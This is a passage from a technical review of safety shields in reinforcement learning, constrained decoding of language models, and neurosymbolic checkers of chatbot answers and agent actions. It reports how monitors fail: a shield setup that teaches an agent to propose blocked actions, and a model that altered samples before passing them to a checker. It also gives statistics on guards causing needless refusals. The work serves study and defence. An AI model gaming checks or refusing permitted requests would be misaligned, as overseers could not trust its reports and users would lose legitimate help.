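| Shield | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

With the shield, all four policies performed about equally well and never lost through a crash. Without it, the policy that had trained unshielded did best. The others had experienced few or no crashes to learn from. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

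Carr and colleagues found that removing the shield gradually can reduce this dependence. When they switched it off abruptly after 1,000 training episodes, agents broke the rule 1,867 times during the rest of training and 502 times afterwards. When the researchers phased it out, the numbers fell to 27 and 5. Phasing it out led to far fewer violations than training without a shield, but only the agents that kept the shield had none.

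### What a blocked action explains

If the tank's shield blocks the agent from opening the valve at 9 litres, the shield can output the accurate reason that the level could reach 11. This explains why the shield blocked the action, but not why the network selected it. The network might have misread the level, or learned that opening the valve usually brings a reward.

The training method can make blocked actions even harder to interpret. Alshiekh and colleagues describe an option in which the agent assigns the reward from the replacement action to the action it originally proposed. An agent at 9 litres could then learn to propose "open" because the shield changes this to "closed", which earns a reward. The log would appear to show repeated attempts to overflow the tank, although the agent had learned that proposing "open" at that level closes the valve. If the shield instead removes unsafe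 actions before the agent chooses, the log contains no blocked proposals.

The short programs of Shi and colleagues are easy to read, but they are less informative about why a shield intervenes. The drone's shield intervenes when a command is too far from the backup formula, whether or not the command would have broken a safety rule. The researchers count an intervention as necessary only if it prevents a violation. By that measure, both their shields and VRL's sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

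None of these studies tested whether blocked actions help people understand or predict a policy. The Snake results come closest, and they suggest caution, because policies that looked equally safe with the shield behaved very differently without it. The game also colours each corridor from green to red to show the risk calculated by the shield, not by the snake. A direct test would give people a log of blocked actions and ask them to predict what the policy would do without the shield.

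## Experiments on restricting which tokens a language model may produce

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then picks one. An early token can make it impossible to obey a rule later, just as an agent's early action can. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would make valid text impossible, much as a shield blocks actions. It is mainly used to make models write in formats that other software can read.

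### From a grammar to the next token

Suppose a car must report each decision in JSON, a common data format, as either {"stop": true} or {"stop": false}. A grammar defines which texts are valid. A parser reads the text written so far and keeps a state, which records what the grammar allows next. After {"stop": the state allows only "true" or "false". For each new token, the program does the following:

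1. It updates the parser's state with the previous token.
2. It builds a mask over the vocabulary, with 1 for each token that can still lead to a valid text and 0 for every other token.
3. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which is called renormalisation.
4. It picks a token using these new probabilities.

In symbols, the probability of token t after the text s becomes:

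P_mask(t | s) = P(t | s) · m(t) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) · m(t)

Here P is the model's own probability and m is the mask. If the model gives "yes" 0.5, "true" 0.3, "false" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.1, and the mask allows only "true" and "false", then Z is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The masked probabilities are 0.75 for "true" and 0.25 for "false". The semantic probabilistic layer uses the same kind of formula but applies it to complete outputs rather than one step at a time.

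The parser can be simple if the format is simple. Outlines, a widely used program, turns a JSON schema (a list of the required fields and their permitted values) into a machine with a fixed number of states. A programming language needs a more complex parser, because brackets can be nested to any depth and the parser must keep track of which ones are still open.

Tokens do not correspond one-to-one to the symbols of the grammar. One token might contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field, and the mask must allow that token exactly when the grammar permits the whole sequence. A mistake can let invalid text through or block valid text. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports both kinds of bug in carefully engineered, peer-reviewed systems. It also proves in Lean that the core of one algorithm, GreatGramma, builds the correct mask under stated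 assumptions.

Even a correct mask guarantees valid text only if the model finishes writing. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B to join the last letters of eight names and give its reasoning and answer in JSON. A program could read 82.4% of the answers without a mask and 93.8% with one. The remaining failures with a mask were probably answers that reached the length limit.

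### How masking changes the odds

A mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write it. For example, a model might have only two tokens, a and b, under a rule that forbids "ab". The first token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.01 and b with probability 0.99. After b, each has probability 0.5.

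| Text | Model alone | Model's distribution, given the rule | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| ab | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ba | 5% | 45.9% | 5% |
| bb | 5% | 45.9% | 5% |

The third column comes from deleting "ab" and rescaling the other three probabilities, so "aa" gets 0.009/0.109. Masking gives a different result because it allows both first tokens, since each can lead to valid text. The program therefore picks "a" first 90% of the time, and the mask then allows only a second "a". As a result, "aa" is by far the most common output, even though the unmasked model gives it the lowest probability of the valid texts.

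Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending with a 1, and it wrote one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With the mask, the share ending with a 1 fell to 30%. About half of the strings started with 0, and the grammar then forced the model to finish them as 00000, which doesn't end with a 1.

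Masking can produce a string too often even when the model does not rate it as less likely than the other valid strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings, and masking still produces 00000 half the time. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them, speeds up generation but does not necessarily remove the distortion. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a broad class of such systems samples from the same distorted distribution when a grammar mask is applied.

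### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model generate text without constraints and discards invalid texts. In the two-token example, it takes about nine attempts on average to get one valid text (1/0.109). With a strict grammar and a long text, almost every attempt may fail.

Grammar-aligned decoding, the approach of Park and colleagues, replaces each 1 in the mask with c, the probability that the text would turn out valid if the model continued unconstrained. In the example, c is 0.01 after a and 1 after b. The weights for the first token are then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for b, so the program picks a with the correct probability, 8.3%.

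Calculating c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is intractable for a real model. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from previous samples. It starts with c = 1 for every text that can still become valid, so the first sample is drawn with ordinary masking. If that sample is "aa", the algorithm records that 99% of the probability after "a" went to a forbidden token and lowers c for "a" to 0.01. They prove that the estimates are never too low and approach the true values as the number of samples grows.

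In practice the estimates can improve very slowly. Park and colleagues tested ASAp with the model Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. It came closer than masking to the correct distribution on two kinds of programming problem, but not on a small set of sentence-parsing problems. Its effect on correctness varied widely. ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs on one problem, where masking produced 12, but only 69 on another, where masking produced 363. Sampling more faithfully from the model's distribution helps only when the model gives the right answer a high probability.

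Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write several texts in parallel. Each partial text, called a particle, starts with a weight of 1, and the method repeats these steps:

- Extend each particle by one masked token.
- Multiply its weight by Z, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step.
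- Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that some are copied and others disappear.

Suppose nine of ten particles start with "a" and one with "b". At the second step, Z is 0.01 after "a" and 1 after "b". The nine particles weigh 0.09 together and the other weighs 1, so "aa" gets 0.09/1.09, or 8.3%, of the total weight. But there is a 35% chance that all ten particles start with "a", and then every text is "aa" whatever the weights.

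The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Loula and colleagues used ten particles on four tasks, with Llama 3 70B for data science and versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the rest. They scored the molecule task on how drug-like the molecules were and the other three on accuracy, all from 0 to 1.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science code | Database queries |
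|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | not used | 0.559 |
| Masking with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | not used | 0.597 |
| Full method with extra checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the distortion brought modest gains on two tasks and none on planning goals. Most of the improvement on the first three tasks came from the extra checks and from copying promising particles. For data science, the check ran the unfinished program on a test case to see whether it crashed. For planning goals, it simulated a plan to see whether the result matched the goal. These checks provide information about meaning that a grammar lacks, and they rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

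Training can also reduce the need for repeated sampling. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar without examples of correct outputs. The reward, computed with a fixed reference model, combines the probability of the output given the input with that of the input given the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training raised the score by an average of 9.8 points when the program always picked the most probable allowed token.

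### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark), joining the last letters of words, and puzzles about objects changing places. Their widely cited paper, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, concluded that format restrictions reduce models' ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more. The table shows four of the models' scores on the maths problems, in percent, averaged over variations of the prompt.

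| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no schema | JSON, fixed schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

These scores come from instructions in the prompt, with no mask, so they are not evidence that masking harms reasoning. Some of the losses may also come from parsing errors rather than worse reasoning. A parser failed on 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the maths problems, which could account for most of its drop. Tam and colleagues reply that parsing errors are not the main cause, because Llama 3 lost 38 points on the last-letter task although only 0.15% of its answers failed to parse. This is convincing for Llama 3, but it doesn't rule out parsing errors as the main cause of Claude 3 Haiku's drop.

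Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce valid JSON. On the last-letter task, every answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo in this mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered without working anything out first. A stricter constraint can prevent this by fixing the order of the fields. On the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% with an enforced schema, 87.0% in JSON mode and 94.6% in ordinary text. On last letters, it scored 86.1% with the schema, 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in ordinary text. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary text or better, possibly because it limited the available answers.

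Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a grammar with a finite number of valid outputs limits which problems a model can solve. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", for example, the model must answer in one step, and a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per step. It then cannot decide in general whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets, unless two classes of problems that most experts believe are different are in fact the same. A suitable model can solve this problem if it can write intermediate steps first. The proof does not apply to a schema with a free-text "reason" field, because such a field allows an unlimited number of outputs.

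Their method, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only between two markers that enclose a formula. They tested it on maths problems with variables in place of the numbers, using a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. These are the accuracies for four of the nine models, in percent:

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
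|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

For the nine models without reasoning, the mask changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points. The fully masked system's usual disadvantage therefore came from the missing reasoning, not the mask. When the models could reason, masking only the formulas raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points.

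*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. It tested models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, asking for answers in JSON and three other formats, with and without the mask. For six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Models recovered much of the loss when they wrote the answer first and formatted it afterwards. In a separate test of writing quality, Qwen3-8B scored 13.7 points lower when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but 6.1 points lower when it wrote freely and then converted the text.

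Newer closed models lost little or nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average with a format than without one, whether or not a mask enforced it. GPT-5.4-nano also did well when the prompt asked for a format. But with a mask for XML, another data format, its maths score fell by 59.4 points, although a JSON mask raised it by 2.2. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model, but it shows that a mask can sharply lower scores even when asking for a format in the prompt does not.

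Nguyen and colleagues argue that most earlier comparisons were unfair because the prompts differed as well as the decoding, an objection the software company dottxt had already raised in 2024. They prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows that answer. At each step, masking divides the answer's original probability by Z, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, and Z is never greater than 1.

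This result is compatible with the distortion in the two-token example. If "ba" is the correct answer, masking leaves its probability at 5%, whereas grammar-aligned decoding would raise it to 46%. Masking is no worse than using no constraint, but it can be much worse than using the same constraint properly. The proof also doesn't cover masks that change the model's reasoning.

The experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 family released in 2026. The table gives percentage accuracy on the last-letter task with four names. The mask enforced the JSON format and an answer of exactly four letters.

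| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, no mask | Reasoning inside JSON, mask | Free reasoning, then JSON, no mask | Free reasoning, then JSON, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |

The mask helped in every case, but some of the gains depend on strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct JSON as a failure if the model put it inside a code block, although many programs would accept it. The four-letter rule also gave the system information about the answer. For Llama3-8B with free reasoning, enforcing the format alone added nothing, and this rule produced the entire 17.4-point gain.

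In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, all four models scored best when they reasoned freely before the mask was applied. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) introduced the version tested, which switches the mask on when the model produces a marker for the end of its reasoning. The mask may start too early if that marker can also occur within the reasoning. Constraining the reasoning itself is riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped in these tests, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME, a maths competition, by 6.6 points.

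*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) tested constraints while a model reviewed its own work. Accuracy fell from 50% with free text to 38% with a constrained structure. Switching to the constrained structure turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into correct ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.059). The switch changed both the structure and the token mask, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

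### Benchmarks for schemas and typed code

Real schemas are more complicated than the two-field schemas in most of these experiments. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) collects about 10,000 real-world schemas and pairs them with the official tests for the JSON Schema standard. It compares six systems, including those of OpenAI and Gemini, on speed, output quality and how many types of constraint they support. The results exposed gaps in the existing systems, so a claim of guaranteed compliance should specify which schema features it covers.

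A schema might require an invoice total to be a number, but a wrong number also satisfies it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores whether the values are correct as well as whether they fit the schema. It also cites ExtractBench, which pairs 35 PDF documents with schemas and 12,867 correct field values. Leading models available in early 2026 had a pass rate of only 4.6% on those fields. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) finds that masking disallowed tokens removes structural errors but leaves errors of meaning, and that the extent of these remaining errors depends on the model's size.

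Constraints on computer code can enforce types as well as grammar. A type system records whether each value is a number, text or something else, and rejects a program that tries to divide a name by two. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) uses a mask to block tokens that would make it impossible to complete the program with correct types. In TypeScript, a popular language for web applications, this more than halved compilation errors across a range of models. Whether the models were writing, translating or repairing code, it also consistently increased the share of programs that worked as intended.

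Enforcing grammar alone can also make generated code more correct. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a mask for the programming language Go improved the results of every tested model on three benchmarks that run the generated programs. Code is a favourable case because a program that does not compile cannot pass any test. But compiling does not guarantee correct behaviour, since a well-typed function that should add two numbers can still subtract them.

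Speed depends on how much work the software can do in advance. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report preparing a grammar 17.71 times faster than earlier methods without slowing the construction of each mask. Nguyen and colleagues report that using a second request to convert free text into JSON nearly doubles the number of tokens, while switching the mask on within one answer adds fewer than 15 tokens.

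### What valid text reveals about the answer

Constrained decoding lets people directly control the form of a model's output. An engineer can add a field to a schema and enforce it from the next answer onwards, without retraining the model. But masking disallowed tokens requires access to the model's probabilities, so users of closed models are limited to the formats that the provider supports. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast supported constrained decoding only for JSON.

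Like other hard constraints, restricting tokens controls the form of an output and can hide errors in its content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema" the worrying case for small models. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often this happens when models translate English into logical formulas. Without a mask, 57% of Llama-3.1-8B's translations compiled and 32% were correct. With one, 86% compiled and 39% were correct, but the share that compiled and were wrong rose from 25% to 47%.

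A schema can make the true answer impossible. Suppose a car's log must give the reason for each stop as "pedestrian" or "red light". If the car stops for a cyclist, the mask forces the model to choose one of the two. In a similar experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only other words, such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although suitable words were available.

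A field called "reason" does not show how the model reached its answer. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers, the reason came after the answer and so could not have contributed to it. A schema can require the reason to come first, but it cannot make the answer follow from that reason. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model correctly listed the last letters of four names as o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". A rule requiring four letters changed this to "oyaa", which is correct but hides the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its original answer.

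Storing Z with the text would preserve some of this information, as a record of forbidden outputs does for a repair layer. A program already calculates Z for every token, and the value of 0.01 at the second step of "aa" shows that the mask excluded 99% of the model's probability there.

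## Experiments on checking language models against written rules

A grammar can force an airline's chatbot to answer "refund" or "no refund", but it cannot check which answer the airline's policy supports. For that, a program needs the policy as logical rules and the customer's situation as facts. Such systems usually work in four steps:

| Step | How it works | Exact or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Formalise the policy | A language model drafts the rules, and a person may correct them | Learned, unless a person writes or reviews every rule |
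| Extract the facts | A language model reads the answer, or a program reads the fields of a proposed action | Learned for free text, exact for database fields |
| Apply the rules | A solver or ordinary program works out what follows | Exact |
| Act on the verdict | A program blocks the output, or a language model rewrites it | Exact for blocking, learned for rewriting |

If a solver's verdict depends on five facts and a language model has an independent 95% chance of reading each one correctly, it has a 77% chance of reading all five correctly. With ten facts, the chance is 60%. A misread fact does not always change the verdict, but when it does, the solver's proof of the wrong verdict is still logically valid.

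### Turning a policy into logic

It is easy to formalise a rule incorrectly. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "if the light is green and the road is clear, then forward", and says this means the car can move forward under those conditions. But the formula requires the car to move, so it forbids waiting when the light is green and the road is clear. It also allows the car to drive through a red light, because it applies only when the light is green.

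A solver would enforce this formula without reporting a problem. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes the same danger with ambiguous requirements. If a language model silently picks one reading, later checks can succeed against the wrong specification. The paper compares alternative formalisations with a solver and treats persistent disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. This method cannot detect a misreading that all the versions share.

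*NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined benchmarks for translating English into a logic for describing sequences of events, and removed 48.43% of the data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its own method reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets. With legal rules, the main obstacle was that the vocabulary lacked basic statements the formulas needed.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested how well language models write the rules for symbolic layers. Their benchmark has 18 tasks, including Sudoku, the Warcraft maps and the road scenes of ROAD-R. Each model received a description of the rules and a list of the variables, so it did not have to work out which concepts to use. The researchers used the F1 score to compare the outputs the model's formula allowed with those an expert's formula allowed.

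The best of 11 open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.786 on average, and 7.8% of its formulas had syntax errors. The worst, gemma3-27b, scored 0.040, and 55.6% of its formulas had syntax errors. The test did not include newer closed models, which may do better. Describing the rules in more detail raised the average score across models from 0.330 to 0.455. Models scored 0.575 when they wrote Python code with a constraint library and 0.364 when they wrote directly in the solver's format.

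Bortolotti and colleagues also trained networks with semantic probabilistic layers built from the three language models' formulas. With its best settings, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for each of the 18 tasks, while one of the two smaller models failed on six tasks and the other on seven. On average, networks with usable formulas scored within 0.03 of those with the expert's formulas.

Formulas that allowed too many outputs did little harm in this test. One formula for the Warcraft maps allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as the expert's but lowered the F1 score by at most 0.03, probably because the network had learned from its training examples to avoid most of the extra outputs. This gives little reassurance about safety rules, which matter most in situations unlike the training examples. A formula for another task, which was too strict and kept only 2% of the valid outputs, lowered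 the score by 0.11, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for correct formulas from the other two models.

### How many valid answers Amazon's checker confirms

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The results below come from a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

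One part of the system splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each into variables and rules. The system merges these into one rule set, which people can inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning, and by default the system proceeds only if all three do. The solver then decides between four verdicts:

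- "Valid" means that the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.
- "Invalid" means that the conclusion contradicts them.
- "Satisfiable" means that the conclusion could be true or false, depending on something the exchange leaves out.
- "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the policy.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't get in. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, which is more than she has. But visitors can buy credits worth $1 each for $0.60, although using them caps the discount at 25%. If she uses 15 credits, the price before tax is $38.125, and she spends $9 on the credits and $23.125 in cash. With tax, she pays about $35.34, so she can get in. Two Claude models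 from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer, while Amazon's system returned "satisfiable" and showed one case with credits and one without.

This verdict depends on how the system formalised "final expense". If the tax applied to the full $38.125 fee, the same purchase would cost about $35.94, and the chatbot would be right.

An and colleagues designed the system mainly to avoid approving wrong answers. They define soundness as:

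soundness = 1 − (wrongly approved answers / all answers checked)

The researchers ran the test on 563 question–answer pairs based on 59 documents. Of these pairs, 377 were valid. The researchers made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. They checked every pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using automatically generated rules that nobody had corrected.

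| Method | Soundness | Valid answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Other answers wrongly approved (of 558) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations agree | 99.4% | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 42.4% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 98.4% | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 50.2% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 976 (86.3%) | 118 (21.1%) | 83.8% |
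| LINC | 99.9% | 75 (6.6%) | 1 (0.2%) | 37.4% |

SelfCheckGPT checks a language model's repeated answers for inconsistencies. LINC translates text into logic for a theorem prover, but it produced no usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

Amazon's system left 962 valid answers, or 85% of them, unconfirmed. Soundness does not reflect this, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the system approved, 10 (5.6%) were not valid, which is a larger share than wrong approvals make up of all decisions. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstaining, and report these other measures alongside it. They argue that an unconfirmed answer is not a failure, since a language model can revise it or an employee can take over. This may be a good trade in a regulated industry, but it means that a model or an employee has to handle most of the correct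 answers again.

The results don't show how much the logic contributes. With one translation, Amazon's system had about the same trade-off between wrongly approving answers and failing to confirm valid ones as the three language-model judges. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also nearly halved the number of valid answers confirmed. A fairer comparison would make the judges as strict as the three-translation system, then count their mistakes.

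AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the paper's main test, soundness was above 99%, but accuracy was 42.4% and the system detected 14.9% of correct responses. The advertised figure may come from a different test.

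An and colleagues spent several hours revising the formalised refund policy of the airline Ryanair by hand, then checked 62 test cases. The share of valid answers that were confirmed rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the cases were not valid, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers had also used about two thirds of the cases while revising the rules.

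One error they found involved an exception. The policy denies refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic version turned both statements into unconditional rules, so the solver ruled out as impossible the case of a passenger who met both conditions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces tools that make such corrections easier and acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined.

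A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because it needs three translations. According to AWS, the service returns findings but does not block anything. The customer's software must decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question.

### Exact rules with uncertain facts

Deciding whether a request is harmful often requires judgement, so *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns probabilities to statements such as "the response refuses the request". A language model answers "True" or "False" to each statement, and the system uses the relative probability of the two tokens. A probabilistic logic program then applies the safety policy. If any rule about unsafe answers reaches a probability above 0.5, the system tells the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if a rule about needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it tells the chatbot to answer. If neither does,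 it recommends keeping the original answer.

In one example, a chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The system gave a probability of 0.867 to "the chatbot refused" and 0.621 to "the context is harmless". The product, about 0.54, was high enough for the system to tell the chatbot to answer, and the chatbot did. If both probabilities had been 0.7, the product would have been 0.49 and the system would have left the refusal in place. Multiplying the probabilities treats the two facts as independent, which may be wrong. Chatterji and colleagues also note that the probabilities are not calibrated.

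The system was tested on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. Every method used Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a separate Qwen model graded the answers. In the table, unsafe compliance means giving harmful help, and over-refusal means refusing or needlessly limiting a safe request.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per request |
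|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

PL-Guard reduced unsafe answers from 44 to 1 but raised needless refusals from 5 to 36. It gave 11 fewer unsafe answers than the language-model judge but refused 23 more safe requests. Which is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal. Needless refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary use, where fewer harmless requests sound dangerous.

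The results also depend on the grader. A simple search for phrases such as "I cannot" put PL-Guard's over-refusal at 34.0% instead of 14.4%. Chatterji and colleagues consider the phrase search too brittle for the main comparison, but they also treat Qwen's verdicts as estimates.

More detailed rules improved PL-Guard up to a point. Unsafe compliance fell from 2.0% with 4 facts to 0.5% with 16, and over-refusal fell from 16.4% to 14.4%. Using 24 facts brought no further improvement. The researchers wrote these policies with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand, so the experiment did not test automatic formalisation. There is also no guarantee that the chatbot will follow the recommendation when it writes the final answer.

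An instruction to a language model can mix requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit, with ones that need judgement, such as a positive tone. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a checker that handles both. A language model splits the instruction into requirements and writes a formula that connects them. NSVIF checks the exact requirements with short Python programs, which a language model also writes, and asks a language model to judge the rest. A solver combines the results.

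Su and colleagues built a benchmark of 820 writing samples, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. The table shows each method's errors when all of them used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Bad samples accepted (of 429) | Good samples rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language-model judge | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with several debating roles | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without Python programs | 81 | 49 |
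| Full NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

Better prompting produced the largest single improvement over the simple judge, and the formula and programs then removed most of the remaining errors. The benchmark favours this approach, because every instruction contains at least one requirement that code can check, and language models are bad at counting words. The advantage was smaller with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with which NSVIF's F1 score was 83.9% and the simple judge's was 76.9%.

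The learned steps caused nearly all the remaining errors. In all 23 wrong acceptances, GPT-4.1 changed the sample while passing it to the checking program, which correctly approved the altered text. An engineer could prevent this by having ordinary code copy the sample. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF scored 37.3%, below the simple judge's 66.6%. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one requirement in 508 of the 820 samples. For example, it classified some requirements about topic as checkable by code, then wrote programs that only searched for a keyword.

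### Rules on an agent's actions

When an agent proposes to cancel a flight, a program can look up the flight in the airline's database without relying on a language model, which might misread the record. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how many agent policies are precise enough for this kind of check. Of 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, 61% stated no requirements, and 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven had rules precise enough for someone to verify a violation.

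Hong and colleagues took two of these seven, an airline assistant and a voice assistant for cars, and added a medical-records assistant with a policy written by language models. After excluding sentences that were not requirements for the agent, they judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. These included 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. For 88 of the 93, simple measures were enough, such as comparing two database fields or showing a fixed confirmation screen.

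Code could not enforce requirements that needed common sense, or those about tone, made-up information or the order of a conversation. An engineer can sometimes make such a requirement checkable by changing it. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest, for example, blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check this exactly, but a customer who asks for "some money for the delay" would get nothing.

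They then ran the agents with and without checks for the enforceable requirements. Every agent also had the full policy in its prompt.

| Assistant | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
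| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

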